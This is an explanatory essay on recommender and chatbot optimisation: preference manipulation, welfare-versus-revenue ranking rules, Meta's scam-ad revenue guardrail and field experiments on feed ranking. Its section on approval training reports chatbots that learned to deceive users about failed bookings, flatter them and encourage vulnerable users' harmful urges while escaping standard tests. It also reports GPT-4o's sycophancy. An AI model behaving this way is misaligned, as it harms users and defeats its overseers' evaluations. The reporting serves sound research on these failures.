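Planning ahead raised current satisfaction by 31%, but users would have found the items worthless by their original standards. The penalty largely prevented this. Engagement fell by about 30%, which Carroll and colleagues describe as slight but a company would probably consider large.

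The researchers designed the simulation to reward manipulation, so it shows that the problem can arise but not how common it is. They wrote in 2022 that nobody had yet measured how much harmful influence on preferences occurs in practice. Real users' preferences also can't be observed directly, so they have to be estimated. The model's estimates ranked the recommenders correctly but overrated the manipulative one, giving it a total of 7.17 when the true figure was 3.36.

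Choosing the baseline is harder still. If a company used only users' initial preferences as the baseline, it would penalise a recommender for introducing someone to chess. Those preferences may also come from years of using the same feed, in which case the company would be protecting its own earlier influence. A random feed avoids deliberate steering, but it still depends on what producers have posted, and it might bore a user until she loses an interest she wanted to keep. Carroll and colleagues' ideal baseline is how people's preferences would develop if they could consider all available content and had full control over that development, but nobody can collect that data. They treat their baselines as cautious stand-ins and accept that the penalty will sometimes block a harmless or beneficial change.

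### Chatbots that learn from approval

A chatbot can influence people more precisely than a feed can, because it writes its own messages in response to what each person says. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) favours personalisation but warns of "preference laundering", in which a system gradually shifts people's preferences towards its own objectives while appearing to serve their wishes.

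*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tests what happens when developers train a chatbot on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The researchers started with a small Llama model that already had safety training. Other language models played the users in four kinds of conversation and rated the chatbot's replies, and the researchers repeatedly retrained it on those ratings.

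| Conversation | Why users approved of bad replies | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style talk | They wanted support for harmful urges | To encourage drug use, theft and violence |
| Booking a trip | They could not see that the booking had failed | To claim success, or talk them out of the trip |
| Advice on a risky choice | They enjoyed the short-term result | To leave out the drawbacks |
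| Political questions | They wanted agreement | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

In these runs, all the simulated users would reward bad behaviour. The researchers then repeated the therapy conversations with only 2% of users like this. The chatbot learned to recognise them from their descriptions and encouraged their harmful urges, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. Adapting to each user in this way gets a system the most approval when users approve of different things.

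Such behaviour is hard to find. If 2% of users are vulnerable, someone who reads 20 random conversations has a 67% chance of seeing none with a vulnerable user. Standard tests for flattery and toxicity showed no difference between the original chatbot and the one trained with that share of vulnerable users.

The users were simulated, and the researchers acknowledge that the advice conversations were unrealistic. In the therapy conversations, the vulnerable users' descriptions implied that they were gullible, which made them easier to spot, but the results held when the researchers removed this cue. The argument requires only that a small minority of real users reward harmful replies and that the chatbot can recognise them.

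Two repairs had limited success. Mixing standard safety examples into the training data, up to 75% of the total, did not remove the harmful behaviour in therapy conversations. The chatbot scored better on safety tests, so this repair mainly made the problem harder to detect. Using another model to filter out harmful conversations before training often helped. But in the booking conversations, the chatbot stopped lying and learned to discourage people from travelling instead, which the filter was less likely to catch.

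### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI found a milder version of this problem in ChatGPT, which had hundreds of millions of users. An update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, had made it noticeably more sycophantic, so it more often agreed with or flattered users at the expense of accuracy or their interests. OpenAI's explanation, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), says the update validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

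OpenAI trains its models on a weighted combination of reward signals, much like a feed's value function. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes this and other changes together weakened its primary signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Suppose the primary signal gives an honest answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while the user signal gives them 0.5 and 0.9. The honest answer scores higher on the primary signal alone, but with equal weights the flattering one scores higher, by 0.75 to 0.65. OpenAI has not published its actual weights.

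OpenAI's tests before release mostly looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because of the users' response. The release finished on Friday 25 April. By Sunday the problem was clear. OpenAI changed the model's instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

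OpenAI says its testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy. *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*, a New York Times investigation by Hill and Valentino-DeVries, gives a different account. As The Decoder summarises it, the version that OpenAI had to withdraw had won its tests because people came back to it more often, and the team responsible for the model's behaviour had warned that it was too sycophantic. If so, retention was part of the problem, because it favoured that version.

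### Repairing approval training

In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI promised to revise its use of feedback to "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction". This would help if people came to regret relying on flattery, but it would do less for someone who stayed satisfied with a chatbot that confirmed a delusion.

OpenAI also said that it would add tests for sycophancy and treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds to stop a release, even when user tests look good. This acts as a limit only if the tests detect the problem. Experiments by Williams and colleagues suggest that general tests can miss a chatbot that singles out a few people. Fortune (2025) reported that experts saw no easy fix, and that a full solution would probably require deeper changes to how companies develop and train models.

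*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) tests for manipulation more directly. It measures how often a model uses manipulative tactics and whether people in the United States, Britain and India change their beliefs and decisions after talking to it about public policy, finance or health. A company could use such a test to find manipulation that users enjoy, but it would have to recruit enough vulnerable people to notice if the model treated them differently.

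Another repair is to give user approval a smaller role. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), which describes a production chatbot, reports that predictions of users' reactions were unsuitable as a direct training target. Users often skipped the thumbs-up button when the chatbot asked a clarifying question and pressed it after the final answer, so the predictions favoured long answers over useful questions. Users also tended to press it at the end of a conversation, when thanks and good wishes were being exchanged, so the predictions favoured flattery. Some uses, such as romantic role-play, had a different mix of positive and negative ratings from others, so the model could predict approval from the type of conversation without judging the reply.

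The team now uses these predictions only as additional scores when choosing among several candidate replies for training. This limits how far training can push the chatbot towards replies that win approval, because the team can only choose from replies the model already produces. The method still favours the more flattering of two otherwise equal replies, so the team relies on its main measure of quality to tell them apart.

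## Ways to rank a value above revenue in the objective

Even a company with a good measure of user welfare needs a rule for what to do when helping users costs money. A later section covers whether welfare and revenue really conflict in the long run. In this invented example, they do:

| Policy | Revenue (R) | Welfare (W) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 50 |
| B | 98 | 60 |
| C | 90 | 80 |

The company could use any of four rules to choose among these ranking policies. The last column below shows which policy it would choose under each rule if advertisers paid three times as much. Revenue would then rise to 300, 294 and 270, and welfare would stay the same.

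| Rule | Formula | Choice | Choice after revenue triples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | Maximise R + λW, with λ = 0.5 | C | A |
| Welfare floor | Maximise R, subject to W ≥ 60 | B | B |
| Revenue floor | Maximise W, subject to R ≥ 99.85% of the highest available R | A | A |
| Strict priority | Maximise W, and use R only to break ties | C | C |

Under the weighted sum, the policies first score 125, 128 and 130, so the company chooses C. After revenue triples, they score 325, 324 and 310, so the company switches to A, the worst policy for users, although nobody decided to care less about them.

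The welfare floor picks B both times, because A never meets the floor and B earns more than C. Strict priority picks C both times, because no other policy matches C on welfare.

The revenue floor also gives the same answer twice, but it protects revenue. It allows a revenue loss of 0.15, and choosing B would lose 2, so the company would reject B even if B's welfare were 1,000. A looser floor of 90% would let C qualify and win. But if A's revenue alone then rose to 110, the floor would rise to 99 and only A would qualify. Under the welfare floor and strict priority, by contrast, no increase in A's revenue can make up for its low welfare.

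### Weights and multipliers as exchange rates

The weight λ sets how much revenue the company will give up for one point of welfare. Moving from A to B costs 2 in revenue and gains 10 points of welfare, or 0.2 per point. Moving from B to C costs 8 and gains 20 points, or 0.4 per point. The weighted sum picks A if λ is below 0.2, B if it is between 0.2 and 0.4, and C if it is higher. If revenue triples, the two moves cost 0.6 and 1.2 per point, so a λ of 0.5 picks A instead of C.

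A welfare floor also has an exchange rate, but the company does not choose it. A common way to enforce a floor is to add a penalty to the objective:

score = R + μ(W − 60)

The multiplier μ is the penalty for each point of welfare below the floor. An algorithm raises μ while welfare is below 60 and lowers it, but never below zero, while welfare is above 60. At μ = 0.3, the three policies score 97, 98 and 96, so B wins. After revenue triples, A wins at first, with 297 against B's 294. Because A's welfare is 10 points too low, the algorithm keeps raising μ, and B wins again once μ passes 0.6. Unlike a weighted sum, which fixes the weight on welfare and lets welfare vary, this method fixes the required level of welfare and adjusts the penalty to meet it. However, welfare can stay below the floor until μ has risen enough.

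Managers can also use the multiplier to see what the floor costs. Suppose the company can give different policies to different users. Lowering the floor from 60 to 59 would then earn it 0.2, and raising it to 61 would cost 0.4. After revenue triples, both figures triple, giving managers a larger financial reason to lower the floor.

One weakness of a floor is that it gives no credit for welfare above the minimum. C has 20 more points of welfare than B and 8 less revenue, but the floor rule still chooses B. A company can fix this by combining the two rules and maximising R + 0.5W subject to W ≥ 60. It would then choose C at first and B after revenue triples, but never A.

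### Strict priority needs a tolerance

With a continuous measure of welfare, policies almost never tie exactly, so under strict priority revenue would almost never affect the choice. Suppose a policy D has a welfare of 80.1 and a revenue of 20. Strict priority would rank it above C, even though D earns 70 less in revenue and its lead of a tenth of a point in welfare could easily be measurement error. Noise would often determine which of the best policies was chosen.

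*Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse, Hammond and colleagues, 2022) therefore includes a tolerance, τ, in the strict-priority algorithms it proposes. The algorithms keep every option within τ of the best on the first goal, then choose among those by the second, so a larger tolerance makes the priority less strict. With a tolerance of 5 points, C and D qualify, and the algorithm chooses C for its higher revenue. With a tolerance of 25, B also qualifies and is chosen instead. With a tolerance of 35, A qualifies and is chosen.

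A tolerance works like a floor that moves with the best available result, so the company doesn't have to know in advance what level is achievable. If engineers found a policy with a welfare of 100, a tolerance of 25 would rule out B, while a fixed floor of 60 would still allow it. If the best available welfare were only 40, no policy would meet the fixed floor, but at least one would still fall within the tolerance.

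Small losses can add up, though. Skalse and colleagues prove that the eventual loss on the first goal is at most τ/(1 − γ), where γ is how much each later step counts compared with the one before. If γ is 0.95, a tolerance τ of 1 point per choice could lead to a total loss of up to 20 points. A feed that gave up a little welfare on each post could therefore give up a lot over a session.

### Where to put a floor

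A fixed floor needs a level that the company can defend, but survey scores have no natural passing mark. In the example, the company can use B if the floor is 60. If the floor is 61 and everyone must get the same policy, it has to use C and lose another 8 in revenue, so even a one-point difference is worth disputing. A company could set the floor at the score measured before a change, so that no new feature may make users worse off, but this would also preserve any existing problems.

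Zero harm is rarely achievable, but a floor can require fewer scam advertisements without requiring none. In a court case about such advertisements, Meta argued that its terms of service do not promise the "impossible task" of keeping users from ever seeing misleading content, according to MediaPost's *Meta Pushes Court To Toss Scam Ads Suit* (2026).

Measurement error can also let through profitable changes that push welfare below the floor. Suppose the floor is 60, the company's estimate of welfare has a standard error of 2 points, and a team proposes a profitable change whose true welfare is 57. The change has about a 7% chance of scoring 60 or more in a test. If the team tests 20 equally bad versions, the chance that at least one passes is about 75%. The company could make this less likely by requiring a margin above the floor or by repeating the test on any version that passes.

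A floor on average welfare may not protect the worst-served users, so a company could set a separate floor for them. Skalse and colleagues cite methods that similarly limit the worst outcomes instead of the average.

Many rules also depend on a classifier, a model that estimates how likely a post or advertiser is to break a standard. The company must choose how high that probability must be before it acts, and this choice sets another exchange rate. Suppose the model accurately estimates that each of 1,000 advertisers has an 80% chance of being a fraudster. Banning them all would stop 800 fraudsters and 200 honest businesses. A company that sets the threshold at 80% treats one wrongly banned business as being as bad as four fraudsters left in place. At a threshold of 95%, the ratio is 19 to one.

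With a higher threshold for acting on suspected fraud, fewer honest advertisers lose customers, but more users lose money to fraud. Better evidence, such as an identity check, can reduce both kinds of error, but it costs money.

### What happens when systems learn under these rules

Kuaishou has used constraints in a live recommender. In *Two-Stage Constrained Actor-Critic for Short Video Recommendation*, Cai, Xue and colleagues (2023) aimed to maximise the total time users spend watching, subject to minimum numbers of responses such as likes, follows and shares. They rejected a weighted sum because it is hard to find weights that reflect what the company wants.

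They also had trouble with the standard multiplier method. Each floor needs its own multiplier, and testing many combinations takes too long when each requires retraining the system. Likes and shares are much rarer than watch times, so watch times partly obscure them in a single model, as they would obscure Kuaishou's survey answers. Using separate models improved predictions by 0.19% for watch time and 0.14% for interactions, and the researchers consider even a 0.1% improvement significant.

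Their solution has two stages. They first train one policy for each kind of response, such as a policy that gets as many likes as it can. They then train the main policy to increase watch time while staying close to the others. With only one other policy, the formula for how often the system shows a video is:

probability ∝ (probability under the likes policy) × exp(watch-time advantage / λ)

Suppose the likes policy shows video X 80% of the time and video Y 20%. If Y has a watch-time advantage of 1 over X and λ is 1, the final policy shows Y 40% of the time. If the advantage rises to 3, it shows Y 83% of the time. A large enough watch-time advantage can therefore outweigh the preference for likes. Cai and colleagues started with floors, but their final method is closer to a weighted sum. They call their constraint soft, and they gave all the multipliers the same value instead of searching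 for the best one for each.

In live tests, the method beat the alternatives on both watch time and interactions, and Kuaishou launched it fully. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Short Video Recommendation* (2022) reports similar gains in live tests of an earlier version, which treated sharing and downloading as the secondary goals. These results show that a large recommender can pursue one goal while taking account of others, but not that it can keep those others above a strict minimum. Likes and shares are also forms of engagement, so a company that wanted to set a minimum for welfare could replace them with predicted survey answers.

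The evidence on strict priority comes from small simulated tasks. Skalse and colleagues tested three of their algorithms, setting each to minimise a safety cost first and maximise a reward second. They ran each algorithm ten times per task.

| Task | Safety cost | Result with strict priority |
|---|---|---|
| Balance a pole on a cart | Leaving a safe area | All three were quite safe. One matched the reward of ordinary algorithms, and two were more cautious and earned less |
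| Cross a grid to a goal | Entering unsafe squares | The safest algorithm earned no reward. The other two were less safe but earned more than rival methods with similar safety |
| Drive through a busy junction | Collisions | All three crashed about as often as a driver acting at random, but they still learned to earn more reward |

The grid result shows that strict priority can sacrifice much of the second goal when the first leaves little room for it. The junction result is more worrying for a company that wants to protect users. Skalse and colleagues say that the algorithms "fail gracefully" because they move on to optimising the second goal when the first is too hard. In a feed, a system that could not learn to improve welfare would move on to maximising revenue, even though its formula still put welfare first. The company would therefore have to check the outcome as well as the formula.

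Skalse and colleagues also prove that their algorithms converge on the right policy under certain conditions. For one family, these include having a finite set of situations and trying every action in every situation infinitely often. No feed can meet the second condition. The guarantee covers only the final policy, not the learning period. Tercan and Prabhu (2024), in *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning*, describe the few earlier methods in this area as rules of thumb without guarantees, some of which could fail to reach the goal. They propose fixes and a new algorithm, which they demonstrate on benchmark problems. Training a large system to follow a strict priority is therefore still hard, even though the priority itself is easy to specify.

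### Meta's limit on lost revenue

Companies often use guardrails, which limit how far one metric may fall while a team improves another. A guardrail can protect either welfare or revenue. Facebook used one to protect engagement in 2020, when Zuckerberg would not extend a change to reshares if it caused a material loss of "meaningful social interactions".

In November 2025, Reuters described a guardrail at Meta that protected revenue. The story, which appears in the Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*, draws on internal Meta documents about advertisements for scams and banned goods. Meta had projected that these ads would bring in about 10% of its 2024 revenue, or $16 billion. Its spokesman, Andy Stone, called that estimate "rough and overly-inclusive" and said the true figure was lower but did not give it.

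According to a February 2025 document, the team that vetted suspicious advertisers could not take actions that would cost Meta more than 0.15% of its total revenue in the first half of that year, or about $135 million out of $90 billion. The manager in charge told staff to be cautious because "we have specific revenue guardrails". Stone replied that the figure came from a revenue projection document and was not a hard limit.

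If the limit worked as the document describes, it was a revenue floor of 99.85%, like the one that rules out B in the worked example, but it applied to a team's actions rather than to a ranking formula.

The $135 million allowance also covered legitimate advertisements that the team blocked by mistake. If these made up a fifth of the lost revenue, only $108 million would be left for stopping real scams. According to another document, Meta earned $3.5 billion every six months from scam advertisements with a "higher legal risk". The team could probably block more than $135 million worth of advertisements, because other advertisers can buy the space, but the allowance was still small compared with Meta's revenue from scams.

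According to the documents, Meta banned advertisers only if its automated systems were at least 95% certain they were committing fraud. It charged likely scammers below that threshold more to win ad auctions, and called these higher prices "penalty bids".

A penalty bid charges suspected scammers more for an advertising slot, but those who make enough money from it can still pay. Suppose a slot normally costs $4 and Meta charges suspects $6. A scammer who makes $10 from the slot will still buy it, but an honest shop that makes $5 and is wrongly suspected will not. Penalty bids can still reduce fraud overall. Stone said tests showed fewer scam reports and slightly lower total advertising revenue. According to the documents, higher prices on the remaining scam advertisements offset part of the lost revenue.

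Meta also planned to cut the share of its revenue from scams, illegal gambling and banned goods from 10.1% in 2024 to 7.3% by the end of 2025, 6% by the end of 2026 and 5.8% in 2027. Stone said that user reports of scam advertisements had fallen by 58% in 18 months, and that Meta had removed more than 134 million pieces of scam advertising so far in 2025. Platformer's *Meta has a scam problem* points out that Google removed 415 million scam advertisements in 2024. Removal counts give little indication of how many scam advertisements remain, however, and the article also points out that no platform publishes how common scams are.

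### When enforcement cost too much

Reuters reported in December 2025 that Meta had earned more than $18 billion from Chinese advertisers in 2024 and calculated that about 19% of it came from scams and other banned content. A special team cut the share to 9% in the second half of 2024. Meta then asked the team to pause after a change of strategy and "follow-up from Zuck", according to a document. By mid-2025, the share was back to about 16%. Stone said that the team was always temporary and that Zuckerberg had told staff to redouble their efforts worldwide.

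In May 2025, Meta staff found that 800 accounts had run $28 million of rule-breaking advertisements in a month. Most of this was through accounts with special protection for Meta's Chinese partner agencies. One employee asked whether Meta would punish the agencies. Another said no, because "the revenue impact is too high". Staff instead proposed closing accounts responsible for $2.8 million a month, but first wanted to check that colleagues in charge of advertising growth would not object.

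In *Former Meta integrity chief says new report reveals 'disappointing' ad fraud epidemic*, Rob Leathern, who once ran Meta's business integrity work, told Lazarus (2025) that Meta could instead measure how often each partner's advertisements break the rules and drop any partner whose rate stays above a threshold. This rule would be a welfare floor because a partner could not get around it by spending more.

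According to another story in the Pulitzer Prize-winning series, Meta estimated that checking every advertiser's identity would cost about $2 billion to introduce and could reduce its revenue by up to 4.8%, 32 times the share in the guardrail. It decided not to introduce the checks unless the law required them. Stone said that verification is no "silver bullet" and works best alongside other measures.

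Taiwan did require it, with a fine of $180,000 for each scam advertisement from an unverified advertiser. Meta's staff calculated that the fines for disobeying would exceed its profit in Taiwan, and Meta complied. The fine had made the safer policy the more profitable one, so Meta did not have to rank users above revenue to adopt it. In the worked example, a fine of 15 on each of A and B would reduce their revenue to 85 and 83, so even a company that cared only about money would choose C.

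But Meta's systems then showed many of the blocked advertisements to people in other countries, which recovered much of the revenue and moved the harm there. A system can therefore meet a floor that covers one country while users as a whole gain much less.

### Lawsuits and the European Commission

The revenue guardrail has since become part of several lawsuits. CBS News' *Santa Clara County sues Meta in California* reports that the county and the Consumer Federation of America, an advocacy group, accuse Meta of holding back work against scams when it would cost too much revenue. Meta said the county's claim distorts its motives and that it would fight the case. In October 2026, Rhode Island became the first US state to sue Meta over scam advertisements, according to *Attorney General Neronha sues Meta for fraudulent advertisements*, from the state Attorney General's Office. No court has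 yet upheld these allegations, and the suits draw on the documents that Reuters reported, so they add little independent evidence about the guardrail.

The European Commission, which has made its own investigation, says in *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (3 December 2026) that millions of scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram have produced billions of impressions in the European Union. Help Net Security's *Meta risks hefty EU fine over millions of scam ads* (2026) reports that Meta named scam advertising as a risk in each of its first four annual risk reports, and that the Commission believes the risk stayed largely the same throughout. Stone wrote that Meta "flat out" rejects the findings and that it removed more than 159 million scam advertisements in 2025, 92% of them before anyone reported them.

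If the Commission confirms its findings, it can fine Meta up to 6% of annual revenue. Associated Press' *EU regulator calls on Meta to overhaul how it handles scam ads* puts Meta's 2025 revenue at over $200 billion, so the maximum fine would be more than $12 billion. One of the documents Reuters saw anticipated penalties of up to $1 billion, far less than the $7 billion a year Meta earned from the riskiest scam advertisements.

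## What field experiments with other ranking rules found

Meta's documents concern one company's decisions about advertisements. Researchers outside the companies have tested other rules for ranking ordinary posts. They changed the feeds of thousands of people and measured the effects on their opinions and the time they spent on their feeds. Unlike the participants in Burton and colleagues' experiment, these people were reading their own feeds and could stop whenever they liked.

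Such experiments used to require the platform's cooperation, which companies rarely give, according to *Platform-Independent Experiments on Social Media* (2025), from CSMaP, a research centre at New York University. Researchers can now often run them without it. A browser extension can intercept the posts a platform sends to someone's computer and reorder them before they appear, and Bluesky, a smaller network similar to X, lets outsiders build their own feeds.

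Most of these experiments measure affective polarisation, meaning hostility towards supporters of the opposing party rather than disagreement about policy. Researchers usually ask people to rate each party's supporters on a "feeling thermometer" from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Someone who gives her own side 75 and the other side 35 has a gap of 40.

### Switching the algorithm off and on

The simplest alternative to engagement ranking is a chronological feed, which academics working with Meta gave to some Facebook and Instagram users during the 2020 US election. The change lowered their use of the platforms and substantially altered the political content they saw, but the academics detected no effect on polarisation or political attitudes, as Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) recount in *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm*. Related experiments that limited reshares, demoted sources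 that shared the user's politics or removed political advertisements didn't reduce polarisation either.

Gauthier and colleagues' experiment suggests that switching an algorithm off may be a poor test of what it does. In the summer of 2023, they paid 4,965 American users of X to use either the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks. About a quarter had already been using the chronological feed, so the researchers could study switches in both directions.

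| Outcome | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement | +0.14 standard deviations | −0.06 (could be chance) |
| Conservative views on policy and current events | +0.12 | No significant change |
| Affective polarisation and party loyalty | No significant change | No significant change |

The algorithm showed people fewer posts by news organisations (11% of the feed, versus 27% in the chronological feed) and more by political activists. People who switched it on started following more conservative activists. Users keep following such accounts after the algorithm is off, so their feeds, and perhaps their opinions, don't return to what they were.

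People who had already chosen the chronological feed were older and better educated than the rest. Gauthier and colleagues adjusted for such differences but acknowledge that the two groups may also differ in ways they did not measure. If their explanation is right, companies that test a feature by taking it away from long-standing users may detect very little of its effect, but they can measure the full effect with a holdout of users who never had the feature.

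### Moving hostile posts down

A platform could target only the posts most likely to cause hostility, rather than reorder the whole feed chronologically. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, tested this approach on X with 1,256 people. A language model flagged political posts that expressed at least four of eight attitudes, such as partisan animosity, support for political violence and opposition to bipartisan cooperation. These posts made up about 11% of participants' feeds.

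The researchers ran two experiments at the same time. Participants first used their feeds normally for three days. For the next week, the researchers' extension moved marked posts far down the feed in one experiment and added extra marked posts in the other. Each experiment had a comparison group whose feeds stayed the same.

After a week, people who saw fewer marked posts felt 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party than their comparison group, and people who saw more felt 2.5 degrees colder than theirs. The first figure is uncertain (95% confidence interval 0.15 to 4.06), but the opposite result in the second experiment makes it more credible. People who saw fewer of the posts also felt less angry and sad while scrolling, but the researchers detected no difference in emotions in the end-of-week survey.

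In this first version of the paper, the researchers found no significant change in time spent, likes or reposts, and concluded that any effect on engagement was probably small. *Science* published a later version in 2025. According to ScienceBlog, people with fewer marked posts spent somewhat less time on X and liked fewer posts overall, though they engaged at a slightly higher rate with the posts they saw. The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility* also reports both decreases. An experiment of this size that finds no significant loss of engagement is therefore weak evidence that a ranking causes none.

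### Five rankers on three platforms

A week is also too short to show whether warmer feelings last. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports a six-month experiment, from September 2024 to February 2025, with 9,386 people. It changed feeds on Facebook, X and Reddit at the same time.

Jonathan Stray, who also led *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems*, and the other organisers found some of the ranking algorithms, or "rankers", for their experiment through a competition. Judges chose eight finalists from 21 entries, according to the Prosocial Ranking Challenge. The experiment used three of the entries, plus two simpler rankers that the organisers added and Google's Jigsaw unit helped to fund.

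- Uprank Bridging moves posts and comments up if they contain reasoning, personal stories, shared interests, compassion, respect or curiosity. Jigsaw's text classifiers score each quality, and the ranker averages the six scores.
- Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic starts with the same average and subtracts points for hostile content.
- Challenging Stereotypes replaces the most political fifth of the posts, mainly with ones that defy expectations about liberals and conservatives, such as a report that Texas produces more solar energy than California.
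- Diverse Approval replaces posts about political and social issues with ones that a language model expects both the average Republican and the average Democrat to find valuable, interesting and engaging. This is bridging with a model's guesses in place of people's ratings, and the team did not systematically check the guesses.
- Add News inserts posts from 95 outlets that two rating organisations consider reliable. It matches them to the user's interests and limits them to 15% of the feed.

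The second ranker's formula is roughly:

score = bridging − ½ × divisive rhetoric − ½ × toxicity

Divisive rhetoric here covers fearmongering, stereotyping and outrage, and toxicity includes insults and threats. Suppose a calm explanation of a tax rule scores 0.4 for bridging and 0 for both divisive rhetoric and toxicity. An angry personal story about the same rule scores 0.5 for bridging, 0.4 for divisive rhetoric and 0.2 for toxicity. Uprank Bridging would put the angry story first. Subtracting for divisive rhetoric and toxicity lowers the story's score to 0.2, so the explanation ranks higher.

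The extension sent roughly the first 50 posts on each page to the researchers' server, which returned them in the new order. The server also received the control group's posts but returned them unchanged, so both groups had the same delay. Every participant first had at least two weeks of normal ranking, so the researchers could measure how much they used each platform.

### What the five rankers changed

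Across all five rankers, polarisation fell by 0.027 standard deviations, enough to move a person from the 50th percentile to the 49th. The measure combines the thermometer with questions about having friends in each party. The thermometer gap alone narrowed by 1.5 points from an average of about 40, a change significant only at the 10% level. Stray and colleagues note that the gap has been growing by about 0.6 points a year in the United States, so a 1.5-point drop would undo about two and a half years of growth.

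People also became slightly more trusting of others in general. The researchers found no effect on well-being, news knowledge, empathy for the other party or support for political violence.

The table gives the results for each ranker. Polarisation and reported experience are in standard deviations, and time is in minutes a day. A dagger marks results significant at the 5% level. The last column is the researchers' combined estimate, which is not an exact sum of the three columns before it.

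| Ranker | Polarisation | Reported experience | Facebook time | X time | Reddit time | Combined time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | −0.015 | −0.025 | −0.30 | +0.15 | −0.19 | −0.26 |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | −0.042† | −0.016 | −0.37† | +0.48† | −0.22† | −0.06 |
| Challenging Stereotypes | −0.020 | −0.064† | −0.46† | +0.36† | −0.14 | +0.06 |
| Add News | −0.044† | −0.068† | −0.38† | +0.19 | −0.04 | −0.03 |
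| Diverse Approval | −0.011 | −0.010 | +0.06 | −0.51† | +0.01 | −0.30† |
| All five | −0.027† | −0.038† | −0.37† | +0.32† | −0.20† | −0.19 |

Only two of the five ranking rules, "Add News" and "Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic", significantly reduced polarisation on their own, and the experiment was too small to show that they work better than the other three. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement* describes it as encouraging that all five estimates point the same way. However, all five comparisons use the same control group, so a chance shift among its members would have moved every estimate in the same direction.

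The overall result could also be due to chance. The researchers had planned to examine ten main outcomes. If no ranker had affected any of them and the outcomes were independent, at least one would still have looked significant at the 5% level about 40% of the time.

Piccardi and colleagues also reduced hostility by changing what people saw, which makes chance a less likely explanation for the Challenge's result. Stray and colleagues describe the two effects as similar in size (1.5 points in the Challenge and 2.1 in Piccardi and colleagues' experiment), but the figures measure different things. The 2.1 points are a rise in warmth towards the other party. In the Challenge, people appear to have become slightly warmer towards the other party and slightly cooler towards their own, and the 1.5 points include both.

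### Better on one value, worse on another

The researchers measured experience by asking people whether, on each platform in the past two weeks, they had made a meaningful connection, learned something useful, been affected negatively or seen something bad for the world. Answers became slightly less favourable overall, mainly because of Add News and Challenging Stereotypes. Both added posts to people's feeds from accounts they had not chosen to follow. News can also be depressing, and people may dislike posts that contradict what they believe.

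Add News was estimated to reduce polarisation the most and to harm users' experience the most, so a company that ranked posts by users' satisfaction might reject it. Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic reduced polarisation by almost as much without significantly worsening users' experience, so reducing polarisation does not necessarily conflict with keeping users satisfied.

Add News also failed at its original purpose of making people better informed. On quizzes that asked which of five recent headlines were true, its users did slightly worse than the control group. The difference could be due to chance, but its 95% confidence interval runs from −0.22 to +0.04 standard deviations, so a substantial improvement is unlikely. A few headlines are a crude test, and people may have got the main stories elsewhere. Still, the result is a warning to any company that plans to use publisher scores to give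 its users more accurate beliefs, because people can see more reliable news without learning more from it.

### An engagement feed built by researchers

A browser extension can only rearrange or add to the posts a platform has already chosen. Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (2026) describes an experiment on Bluesky in which William Brady and colleagues built whole feeds. They randomly assigned 2,000 American Democrats and Republicans to one of three feeds for eight weeks around the 2024 election. One feed ranked posts by predicted engagement and another was chronological. The third, called "diversified extremity", demoted people who post extremely often and posts likely to be toxic, and favoured constructive discussion.

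Before the election, the engagement feed showed people roughly 37% more moral outrage and political content than the chronological feed did, and nearly 80% more after it. Its users came to see their own network as more hostile to the other party and became worse at judging what other people consider acceptable. The diversified feed showed less toxicity and outrage than the engagement feed. After the election, its users enjoyed Bluesky more than users of the engagement feed did.

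A summary of the paper *Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election* reports that the diversified feed reduced the broader category of divisive, moralising and emotional content by only 6–7% compared with the engagement feed, and did not significantly change people's perceptions of how hostile the two sides were.

Its users also rated its individual posts slightly less enjoyable, even though they enjoyed Bluesky as a whole at least as much. If that pattern holds elsewhere, a company that asks only about single posts could reject a feed that users would prefer overall.

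The experiment also suggests why a small change might have a large effect. Only 13.6% of participants engaged with toxic content, and the most active 5% accounted for 75% of that engagement. If other platforms are similar, a system that learns from engagement can get most of its evidence for showing toxic posts from a few people. Limiting their influence would not change how the system treats most users' likes and replies.

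Brady and colleagues found no significant change in what participants themselves posted, liked or shared. The experiment ran on Bluesky, whose users lean left, and two months may be too short for a feed to change people's behaviour.

### How little of social media the experiments covered

The Challenge covered only a small part of participants' social media use. On their computers, they spent an average of about 5.5 minutes a day on Facebook, 3 on X and 1.8 on Reddit. These averages include people who did not use the platform at all. Their phones, where most people do most of their scrolling, kept the normal ranking. The effects on time spent were correspondingly small, at 22 seconds less a day on Facebook, 12 seconds less on Reddit and 19 seconds more on X.

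The participants were also unusual. More than 255,000 people began the screening survey, 17,095 installed the extension and 9,386 kept it for a week. Only 3,739 answered the final survey. People dropped out of each group at similar rates, so the comparison between rankers is probably fair. But the results may not apply to people who would never install such an extension, and 62% of the sample leaned Democratic.

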